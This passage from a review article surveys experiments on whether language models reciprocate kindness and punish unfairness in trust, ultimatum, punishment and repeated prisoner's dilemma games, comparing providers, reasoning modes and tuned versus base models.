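2. A computer simulates five past exchanges in which senders passed $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. Receivers got three times those amounts, $75 in all, and each of those dollars had a 90% chance of going back.
3. The model reads the five results. The prompt asks it to imagine that it is a behavioural economist and to predict what fraction of 100 tokens a new receiver will return.
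4. The model's answer replaces 0.9, and the computer simulates five new exchanges from it. The old ones disappear.
5. The cycle runs 30 times. Yan and colleagues started 30 chains from each of nine ratios between 0.1 and 0.9, or 270 chains per model.

The method works because five exchanges are too little evidence to override the model's expectations completely. Each answer is a compromise between the data and the prior, and the next batch of data inherits that compromise. For an ideal statistical reasoner whose prior belongs to a standard family, the beta distributions, the best estimate is

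r = (a + Y) / (a + b + R)

Here R is the total that receivers got, Y is the total they returned, and a and b describe the prior. The parameter a acts like dollars the reasoner has already seen returned, and b like dollars it has already seen kept.

If a reasoner's prior matches the human results, with a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114, then a is about 6.3 and b about 10.7. Starting from 0.9, the first batch returns about $67.50 of the $75, and the estimate becomes (6.3 + 67.5)/(17 + 75), or 0.80. The next batch is simulated at 0.80 and lowers the estimate to about 0.72. On average, each round removes 18% of the remaining distance to 0.372, so less than 0.01 is left after 20 rounds. Yan and colleagues' chains did typically settle within 20 rounds, wherever they started.

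The average that a chain settles on is more trustworthy than its spread. In theory, the chain reproduces the whole prior if the reasoner draws each answer at random from its updated beliefs. If the reasoner gives its best single estimate each time, the average is still right but the answers vary too little. In the example above, their standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.114. This matters because the comparison with people uses the full shape of the distribution, and nobody knows which way of answering a language model is closer to.

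Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130, where zero is a perfect match. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that receivers would return less than people do. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced distributions with two peaks, as if predicting the behaviour of two types of receiver. Newer or stronger models were not reliably more human-like. How closely a model matched people did not correlate significantly with its score on LMArena, which is based on human votes. Models that matched people more closely tended to produce riskier outputs on a safety benchmark, but this was one of three correlations tested and its p-value was 0.039.

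None of this shows how a model would treat someone who had trusted it. The model is asked to predict what another player will do, and GPT-5.2 could be a generous receiver itself while predicting that others will return little. The design also can't show whether the share returned rises with the amount sent, because each simulated receiver uses one ratio for every transfer and the model has to answer with a single ratio. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the fixed ratio as a limitation.

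In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 was the receiver and decided how much to return after seeing one earlier exchange between other players. The researchers then checked how well different priors, each updated on that exchange, predicted its decisions.

| Prior used for the prediction | Correlation with GPT-4.1's decisions | Typical error in the return ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (every ratio equally likely) | 0.794 | 0.161 |
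| Human results | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4.1's own, from the chains | 0.823 | 0.119 |

GPT-4.1's own prior predicted its choices best, which supports the idea that its forecasts and conduct are related, but it did only slightly better than the human prior. The uniform prior treats all receiver behaviour as equally likely, so its predictions rest entirely on the one exchange that GPT-4.1 had just read about. Surprisingly, they still correlate with GPT-4.1's choices at 0.79. GPT-4.1 seems to have largely copied the receiver in that exchange. Such copying is conformity, which does not require a receiver to respond to how its own sender behaved.

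GPT-4.1's forecasts appear to reflect people's tendency to be kinder to kind partners. Yan and colleagues repeated the procedure with different descriptions of the sender. GPT-4.1 predicted that receivers would return about 18% to a sender described as low in both warmth and competence, 20% to one who was only competent, 35% to one who was only warm, and 45% to one who was both. The simulated senders had passed on the same amounts in every case, so the differences came entirely from the descriptions. Like the forecasts for strangers, these are predictions of other people's behaviour, and GPT-4.1 might or might not behave the same way itself.

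### Wages and effort

Gift exchange provides the more robust human evidence for positive reciprocity and would be a natural next test, but no one appears to have published a gift-exchange experiment in which language models play the workers. The review *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists dictator, ultimatum, trust, public goods and prisoner's dilemma games among the experiments run on models, but no game of wages and effort. The evidence on models therefore comes from the trust game and similar games.

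The closest study to a gift-exchange test is *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), which gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. Promising the models money had no effect on their performance. The study tested incentives, so the models had no generous employer to repay. They could also do most of the tasks accurately from the start, which left little room for extra effort to show. But the result exposes a problem with applying gift exchange to language models, because effort counts as a gift only if the worker gives something up to provide it, and a model has no obvious reason to hold effort back.

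An experimenter could avoid this by copying the laboratory game, in which "effort" is a number that the worker picks from a list showing how many points each level would take away. Some models would receive a high wage chosen by the employer, and others an equally high wage drawn by lot. Higher effort for the chosen wage would be reciprocity, while equal effort for both would suggest a rule about what a well-paid worker ought to do. But losing points may mean little to a model. When Leng and Yuan changed the stated value of 100 points from one cent to $10,000, three leading models hardly changed how they weighed their own payoffs against a partner's.

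## Whether tuned models punish unfair partners

Punishment raises the same problem as effort, because losing points may not matter to a model. Experimenters have mostly assumed that it does, and have measured three kinds of behaviour. In the ultimatum game, a responder can reject a low offer. In second-party punishment, a player gives up points to reduce the earnings of someone who has treated that player badly. In third-party punishment, an observer does the same to someone who has treated another person badly.

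Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Outraged AI* that third-party punishment differs from retaliation because the observer has lost nothing. A judge who fines a burglar, for example, does so to uphold a rule. A model might enforce fairness among strangers but never retaliate on its own behalf, or do the reverse.

### Rejecting low offers

In the ultimatum game, people often reject offers below 20% of the sum (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*). Many models accept less than people do. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, three of four models did so, and GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs.

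In their University of Chicago working paper, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models as both proposer and responder, with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. The model played for itself or advised a person, against a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig ran most combinations 50 times and sorted the behaviour into three modes. In "Spock" mode, a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human" mode, it makes roughly fair offers and rejects low ones. In "altruistic" mode, it gives away well over half.

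| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini comes close to a selfish player in both roles. Mistral and the small Llama made the most generous offers and also demanded the most. Simple kindness does not easily explain this, since a kind responder would accept a low offer. But these averages include prompts in which users asked what they themselves should accept. A model that advises someone else to reject an offer gives up nothing itself and is not retaliating. The small Llama insisted on at least half in every situation except when it played for itself against another AI, where it accepted much less.

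Raising the stakes lowered the minimum share that three of the six models would accept. On the researchers' fitted line, the DeepSeek model's minimum fell from about 24% of $10 to 4% of $10,000. Polachek and colleagues describe a similar effect in people. In an experiment in northeast India, responders rejected low offers less often as the sum rose from 1.6 to 1,600 hours' wages. Rabin's formula also predicts this effect. However, the minimum share did not change with the stakes for GPT-5 mini and Mistral, and it rose for the larger Llama.

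A model's stated minimum only predicts what it would do with a real offer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave twelve small open models a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. He then changed the rules so that the responder got 40 points for rejecting an offer. Rejecting an offer below 40 is no longer a sacrifice under those rules because it earns more points than accepting, so anyone who understands them should reject every such offer.

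Only one model reliably did so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human habit of rejecting offers below about a third better than it fits the payoffs. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected almost every offer in the ordinary game, where offers went up to an even split, so their average rejection rates alone would make them look like they strongly punish unfairness.

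Even a sensible threshold may have nothing to do with retaliation. In a model of fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a responder offered a share s of the sum gets satisfaction

U = s − α(1 − 2s)

where α measures how much she dislikes being behind and 1 − 2s is the gap between the two players. Rejecting gives zero, so she rejects whenever s is below α/(1 + 2α). The proposer's intentions play no part. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates α at 0.454 for Google's Gemma, which implies a minimum of about 24%. A second parameter, β, measures dislike of being ahead, and its estimate is 0.542. Any β above one half makes an even split the best choice for a dictator. People usually mind being behind more than being ahead, and Gemma's choices had the opposite pattern.

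In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it was prompted to be generous and when it was prompted to be selfish in the dictator game, and extracted the difference as a direction. Pushing the model's activity in the generous direction raised both its offers in the ultimatum game and the lowest offer it would accept. If the model rejected offers out of a wish to hurt stingy proposers, generosity would give it little reason to demand more. A single standard of fair division, applied to both offers and rejections, explains the two changes more easily. The push barely affected the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not simply make the model write larger numbers.

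### Paying to punish

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared eight models from four companies, pairing models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. Each model played six one-shot games 100 times. Three were cooperation games: the dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous choices, and a public goods game. The other three were the ultimatum game and one game for each of two kinds of punishment.

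In the second-party game, both players start with 100 points and may give 50 to the other, which the experimenter doubles. The prompt describes a round in which the model gave and its partner did not, so the model has 50 points and the partner 200. The model can then spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In the third-party game, one player gains 30 points by taking from another, who loses 50, and the model can again spend 6 to remove 30 from the taker.

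| Model | Given as dictator | Contributes to the pot | Minimum acceptable offer | Punishes a partner who gave it nothing | Punishes a player who took from someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 96% | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 20% | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 100% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 2% | 8% | 74% | 81% |
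| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 23% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 22% | 79% | 100% |

GPT-4o almost always punished a player who had taken something from someone else in the third-party game, but rarely punished a partner who had failed to give to it in the second-party game. That partner also chose at the same moment as the model. The offences were therefore different, so GPT-4o may have been responding to theft rather than to who suffered it.

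Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time, but this could be a habit of picking the first option rather than strong negative reciprocity. The prompts always listed punishing as Option A. They also listed cooperating as Option A in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and Flash chose Option A at least 96% of the time in all four games. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Li and Shirado did not run a version in which the partner had behaved well, so their results don't show whether Flash would have punished a generous partner too.

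Other experiments give more reason to check whom a model punishes. In Teo's repeated public goods game (*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, 2026), tuned Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes punished players more when those players had contributed more. Only the largest model he tested aimed its punishment at low contributors. Models may also punish because the prompt offers them the option. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of AI agents wrote their own rules by discussion, and in 30 runs they never proposed that members pay to punish each other.

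### What explicit reasoning changes

In all four of Li and Shirado's pairs of models, the reasoning model gave less. Two models from one company can differ in other ways too, so comparisons within a single model are more informative, though the size of the effect varied between models. When GPT-4o had to write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing, its rate of contributing in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Switching on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered the rate only from 99% to 93%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Nobody moves before the model in Li and Shirado's cooperation games, so their results show that reasoning reduces generosity but not how it affects positive reciprocity.

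The effect of reasoning on punishment varies more. Second-party punishment, the closest of these measures to retaliation, fell in all four pairs. In the ultimatum and third-party games, the reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less than their counterparts, while those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more. Li and Shirado argue that reasoning pushes models towards individual self-interest. That fits OpenAI's o1 well, but DeepSeek-R1 demanded 22% of the sum in the ultimatum game, where a selfish responder would accept any offer.

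Another possibility is that reasoning makes models more sensitive to the payoffs, whether that leads them to punish more or less. Of the models Bin Tareaf tested, the only one with reasoning training was also the only one that set its threshold correctly when rejection earned 40 points. In *Outraged AI*, the reasoning models were more sensitive to the cost of punishing than the other models were.

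### A gradual rise or a sudden jump

People punish more as a division becomes more unfair and less as punishment becomes more expensive. To compare models with people, Liu and colleagues had 1,017 adults and 4,068 model agents watch one player divide 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15:15 to 20:10. The observer had 10 points and could pay a set price of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each played as 1,017 characters built from the human participants' ages, genders and personality scores.

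The models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed about the same, while the human rate climbed as the split became more unequal. The cost of punishing affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) reports a similar threshold in GPT models and little effect of cost on DeepSeek-V3, but Qwen-2.5 seldom punished.

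In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) made ultimatum-game offers of different sizes to several models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B roughly matched human acceptance rates, but as offers increased, they switched from mostly rejecting to mostly accepting more suddenly than people do.

A single person with a firm idea of an acceptable offer would also switch abruptly, and the human curve may be smooth partly because it averages people with different thresholds. Fifty runs of one model are more like fifty decisions by one person. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), GPT-4o always punished third parties until the researchers gave it distinct personas. But Liu and colleagues' agents had distinct personas, and their punishment still jumped as soon as the split was unequal.

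The number of points a model must give up to punish has only a weak effect on its decision, which is harder to reconcile with reciprocity. Giving up 9 of 10 points to punish a 16:14 split looks like following a rule against unfairness, as Liu and colleagues suggest models do. If the loss of points hardly affects the decision, it is doubtful that the model is making a sacrifice. Preference training could produce such a rule by turning a mild tendency into near certainty, but these experiments can't test this because they include no base models.

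Liu and colleagues also link punishment to emotion. After seeing the split, each participant rated how pleasant and how intense its feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100. More negative feelings went with more punishment among unfair splits, controlling for the price of punishing. The correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people. Participants punished less often when they weren't asked about their feelings, and this difference was larger for three of the four models than for people.

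The researchers call this causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions, but they varied the question, not the emotion. Asking how a split feels may hint that something is wrong with it. To rule out an effect of answering any extra question, they gave some participants a mathematics problem instead, but they report this comparison only for people. The models' training data also includes many accounts of angry people taking revenge. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises this point about its own finding that inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more ultimatum offers.

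### Over-generous offers and the politeness conjecture

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF may "over-correct for politeness", producing models that give away too much when they bargain. They tested only tuned models, so their data cannot show whether tuning had this effect. GPT-5 mini, which is also tuned, offered 7.5% on average, so if RLHF causes excessive generosity, it does not do so in every model.

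Politeness also does not easily explain why one model's offers varied so much. The larger Llama offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. It may have favoured the user's interests, or it may have treated money as useless to itself. Training it to be a helpful assistant could have produced either tendency, which is not quite the same as politeness.

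The models' stated reasons suggest a different explanation, that their generous offers were poor strategy more than kindness, though Araujo and Uhlig caution that these may not be the real reasons. Many models treated rejection as the main danger and gave money away to avoid it. Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9, to make acceptance more likely. Araujo and Uhlig assume that a person will accept 25%, in which case the user could have kept $7.50. Selfish-looking play can be poor strategy too, since the same responder would reject GPT-5 mini's very low offers.

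Fear of rejection cannot explain every generous offer. Polachek and colleagues had ten models divide money with partners who could reject the division (an ultimatum game) and with partners who could not (a dictator game). A strategic proposer offers at least as much when rejection is possible, but GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more when it was not. These models may treat a dictator game as a question about fairness and an ultimatum game as a bargaining problem, as GPT-4 may have done in Leng and Yuan's games.

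Zakazov and colleagues also mention RLHF as a possible reason why newer models resemble people less than an older GPT-3 model did in the ultimatum game, and Li and Shirado attribute GPT-4o's readiness to cooperate to it. Neither study tested a base model. Studies that did found mixed results. Teo's tuned Qwen models contributed more at the start of a public goods game than their base versions did. *Coopshift* (2026), which covers seven model families, found that average cooperation after SFT was below the base models' level in 66 of 68 game settings, and that it remained lower in 64 after further alignment training. Both studies used repeated games, in which a model may cooperate to secure later gains. Testing the politeness conjecture directly would require giving the same model a one-shot ultimatum game before SFT, after SFT and after preference training.

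## Whether models adjust to a partner over repeated rounds

When a model plays repeated rounds with the same partner, researchers can observe how it responds if the partner keeps cooperating, betrays it or makes amends. But what looks like gratitude in these games may be instrumental reciprocity, which means cooperating now to encourage the partner to cooperate later.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

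In this version of the game, both players choose at the same time in each round and learn the result before the next one starts. A common set of payoffs gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it nice because it starts by cooperating, retaliatory because it defects immediately after the partner does, and forgiving because it cooperates again as soon as the partner does. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, which helps when players defect by accident. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

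A selfish player can have good reason to cooperate with partners like these. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ), on average. Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays at least as well when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ ½

Against tit-for-tat, a player could also defect once and then return to cooperating. This gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so steady cooperation has an equal or higher expected score only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least two thirds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates thresholds of this kind and sets δ above them.

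Two selfish players who know when a repeated game will end should defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. The round before it then has no future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning runs back to round one. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15, but does not count them as a departure from self-interest, because nobody had told the models when the game would end.

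Even if a selfish player knows the game will end after ten rounds, it should cooperate in the first nine and defect only in the tenth if it expects its partner to play tit-for-tat. Cooperation in the last round is therefore much better evidence than earlier cooperation that a player has a motive other than self-interest.

### The conditional cooperation measure

The usual measure of reciprocity in these games is the rate at which a player cooperates after the partner has cooperated, minus the rate after the partner has defected. Tit-for-tat scores 100 percentage points. Players who always cooperate and players who always defect both score zero, so studies need to report the two rates alongside the difference.

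The score also depends on the partner. For example, a grim-trigger player might meet a partner who defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine. The grim-trigger player defects from round two onwards, whatever the partner has just done, so it scores zero even though it reacted very strongly to the betrayal.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a player always cooperates in one ten-round game and always defects in another, and its partner plays tit-for-tat in both. The partner cooperates throughout the first game but defects from the second round on in the other. Across both games, the player cooperated in 9 of the 10 rounds that followed the partner's cooperation and in none of the 8 that followed a defection. The player scores 90 points despite never responding to the partner. A safer test uses programmed partners whose moves do not depend on the model's, such as one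 that always cooperates and one that always defects.

### Early results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, used both of those programs and two versions of tit-for-tat, one that opened by cooperating and one that opened by defecting. They had three versions of GPT-3.5 play six-round games as 450 characters. Some prompts described an altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish person. A control group had prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" or no description.

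The control group adjusted to its partners, but much less sharply than a tit-for-tat player would. In the June 2023 version of the model, its odds of cooperating were 3.65 times higher when the tit-for-tat partner opened with cooperation than when it opened with defection. For a typical character, the estimated probabilities of cooperating from the fitted model were about 69% and 38%, respectively, compared with about 66% when the partner always cooperated. Altruistic characters in the newest version cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner, including the one that always defected, so their cooperation was close to unconditional.

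In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, and most changes to the wording, labels and payoff units made little difference.

Akata and colleagues call this behaviour unforgiving, but it could also be exploitation. In their version of the game, defecting against someone who keeps cooperating earns 10 points a round, compared with 8 for cooperating. When they told GPT-4 in the prompt that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which maximised its own points. But GPT-4 started cooperating again when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, which a purely selfish player would have had no reason to do in a game of known length.

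### Differences between providers and generations

In the largest comparison so far, responses to partners ranged from strong to almost absent. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the length. Affonso randomised the names and order of the options, so a habit of choosing the first option cannot explain the results.

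The models were fairly similar in games of coordination and competition. They coordinated successfully 62% to 85% of the time and scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. Their cooperation rates varied more widely, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games.

| Model | First round | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Last round |
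|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

None of the 25 models cooperated unconditionally. The most tolerant, Ministral 14B, cooperated only 24% of the time after a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall cooperation rate, and its rate also differed the most between cooperative and uncooperative partners, by 88 points. Its high average came from meeting many partners who cooperated.

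For the larger Claude models, that difference is probably not an artefact of pooling, as the 90 points in the example above were. Affonso reports that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, these models cooperated 100% of the time with a program that always cooperates and far less with one that always defects. Pooling could matter more for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that cooperated more after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%). One of the ten games is the El Farol bar problem, in which players want to go out only if most others stay at home, so doing the opposite of everyone else makes sense for reasons unrelated to rewarding defectors.

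The first round is the closest these data come to a neutral condition, because the partner has not yet done anything. None of the models in the table cooperated noticeably more after a kind act than in the first round, but they cooperated much less after an unkind one. So these models mainly show negative reciprocity, in the mild form of withdrawing cooperation. If preference training had made models cooperate unconditionally, or left them with only positive reciprocity, the third column of figures would be much higher.

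Withdrawing cooperation is a much weaker test than giving up points to punish a partner, however, because defecting doesn't reduce a model's score in the current round. Cooperating in the last round does reduce it, and the models differed in how often they did so. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in round nine and in none in round ten, much as a selfish player would against tit-for-tat. GPT-4.1 did nearly the same. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 56% to 57%. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

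Since Opus rarely cooperated after a defection, most of its last-round cooperation probably went to partners who had just cooperated. This is the best evidence in this literature of reciprocity without a future gain. Affonso also raises the possibility that the model doesn't reason backwards from the end of the game. The larger Claude models played each combination of game and partner only once, and the last-round figures are not broken down by what the partner had done.

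Affonso concludes that the provider is the main predictor of cooperation and that training procedures produce the differences. But cooperation rates also vary widely within a provider. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, most of the full range in the study. The often-cited fall in OpenAI's cooperation compares GPT-4o Mini (50.3%) with GPT-5 Nano (1.5%), while the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4%. Google's rise from 8.3% to 56.8% compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash, and the rate fell to 35.7% in the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study included no base models, so it cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of other changes.

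Some of the gap between models also comes from differences in their opponents. The nine largest models played only against fixed programs, while the 16 others also played each other, including several that nearly always defect. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it responded to, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If both models had faced cooperation and defection equally often and responded to each at the same rates as before, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%, reducing the gap from 32 points to 12. This correction is rough because a cooperative model also makes some of its partners more cooperative.

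### The chance of meeting again

People cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. In a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners were shuffled between rounds. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, took their human figures from this experiment and gave five small open models the same payoffs, describing the choices as blue and yellow.

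Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both fixed and shuffled partners. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate was 93% with a fixed partner and 88% with shuffled ones, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87% in both conditions. Unlike people, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

The experiment can't establish that Qwen cooperates unconditionally. Qwen earned 300 points in 100 rounds, the payoff for mutual cooperation in every round, so its partner never defected and tit-for-tat would have produced the same record. The shuffled condition also removed the model's record of a particular opponent and paired it with an agent that had no memory, so it changed more than the chance of meeting the same opponent again. And the prompt listed blue, the cooperative choice, first, so Qwen may have been favouring the first option.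 Akata and colleagues had excluded several small models from their own study, including Falcon 7B, because they picked the first option more than 95% of the time.

Other experiments vary the chance of another round. In *CoopEval* (2026), cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma barely changed between chances of 70%, 80% and 90%. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not adjust to the chance of another round. But with the payoffs used earlier in this section, a selfish player facing tit-for-tat should cooperate at all three of *CoopEval*'s probabilities, because each exceeds two thirds. Similar cooperation rates across that range therefore do not necessarily mean that a model ignores the future.

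*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested a wider range of values and got a different result. Its agents decided whether to help one another in a game where they could also gossip about past behaviour. The study varied the discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff, which has the same role in the calculation as the chance of another round. As this weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.99, most models cooperated more, especially the reasoning models. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) found a less regular pattern in a repeated trust game. Most models did best when the chance of another round was 92.5%, and raising it further helped some and hurt others.

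If a model cooperated regardless of the chance of meeting its partner again, that would be evidence against self-interest as its motive. But it would not show that the model cooperates unconditionally, because a player who repays kindness on principle would also ignore that chance.

### Nice, provocable and forgiving

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, with games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They describe the models as nice, quick to respond to a defection, and generous, which is a more favourable description than Akata and colleagues give.

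Much of the apparent conflict with GPT-4's unforgiving play comes from different definitions of forgiveness. Akata and colleagues looked at whether GPT-4 would cooperate again once its partner had returned to cooperation. Singh and colleagues count a defection as forgiven only if the player cooperates in the next round, before knowing whether the partner has reformed. By their definition, tit-for-tat never forgives, although people call it forgiving partly because it resumes cooperation once its partner does. Their definition also makes forgiveness and retaliation opposites, so a model can't score highly on both, because a player must either cooperate or defect after each defection.

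The clearest test in the tournament changed the partner's strategy mid-game. When a cooperative partner switched to defection, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating almost entirely and stayed that way. The models' behaviour looks more like a general habit of cooperation with a weak response to betrayal than like tit-for-tat.

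The study is hard to rely on, though. Its main text does not name the models. The prompt says the game is an iterated prisoner's dilemma and labels the choices "cooperate" and "defect", so a model may repeat textbook advice. The comparison with people involved ten participants, and the paper contradicts itself on whether models or people adapted faster. It also lists an average payoff of 4.25 for models that cooperated 81% of the time. If that means points per round, the stated rules allow no more than about 3.4 at that rate of cooperation.

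Better evidence for a tit-for-tat pattern comes from games against people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment with 234 participants, most of whom played GPT-5.2. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first. Tit-for-tat described its play best, but it punished a person's defection for longer than people do. With these payoffs, a selfish player does better by cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner whenever the chance of another round is above 35%, so the result doesn't show why GPT-5.2 responds as it does.

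When people could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of those playing with GPT-5.2 cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those playing with another person. Anwar and Georgalos caution that so few players defected in these games that it is hard to tell unconditional cooperation from cooperation that depends on what the partner does.

### Reciprocity or unconditional cooperation

These studies disagree partly because the models themselves differ. Affonso's smaller models all faced the same set of opponents and prompts, yet GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67% of the time after cooperation and 18% after defection, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2% and 1% of the time. Prompts can also matter a great deal. In Phelps and Russell's games, changing only the character's description moved GPT-3.5's average cooperation from 34% for competitive characters to 67% for altruistic ones. In *Coopshift*,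 showing tuned models forty past rounds instead of two also reduced their cooperation, and did so much more than in base models.

The choice of opponent explains most reports of near-total cooperation. Models that play copies of themselves or other cooperative partners may never meet a defection, in which case a reciprocator behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator. Most tuned models cooperate much less when their partner defects. The clearest exceptions are GPT-3.5's altruistic characters, which were prompted to be selfless, and perhaps the unnamed models in the tournament.

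Conditional cooperation is well established in many tuned models, including GPT-5.2, the Gemini 3 models and the larger Claude models. Whether it counts as reciprocity in the full sense depends on the last round, when there is nothing left to gain by cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 stop cooperating then, which points to instrumental reciprocity. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 often continue, so they are the best candidates for full reciprocity. Confirming this would require separating their last-round choices by how the partner had behaved and comparing them with the same models' choices in a single-round game.

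## Base models compared with their tuned versions

Nearly all the experiments so far tested finished assistants. A tuned model is made from its base model, so a difference in their behaviour must come from tuning, though not necessarily from the part that uses human preferences.

Researchers have compared base and tuned models in two ways. In prediction studies, a model reads the record of a game and estimates what a person did next. In studies of play, the model makes the choices itself. For a base model the two tasks are almost the same, because it can only continue a text, so its "choice" is a prediction of what the player in that text would do. Tuning can make a model's own choices differ from its predictions about people, so a tuned model that predicts retaliation well may never retaliate.

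### Predicting what people do

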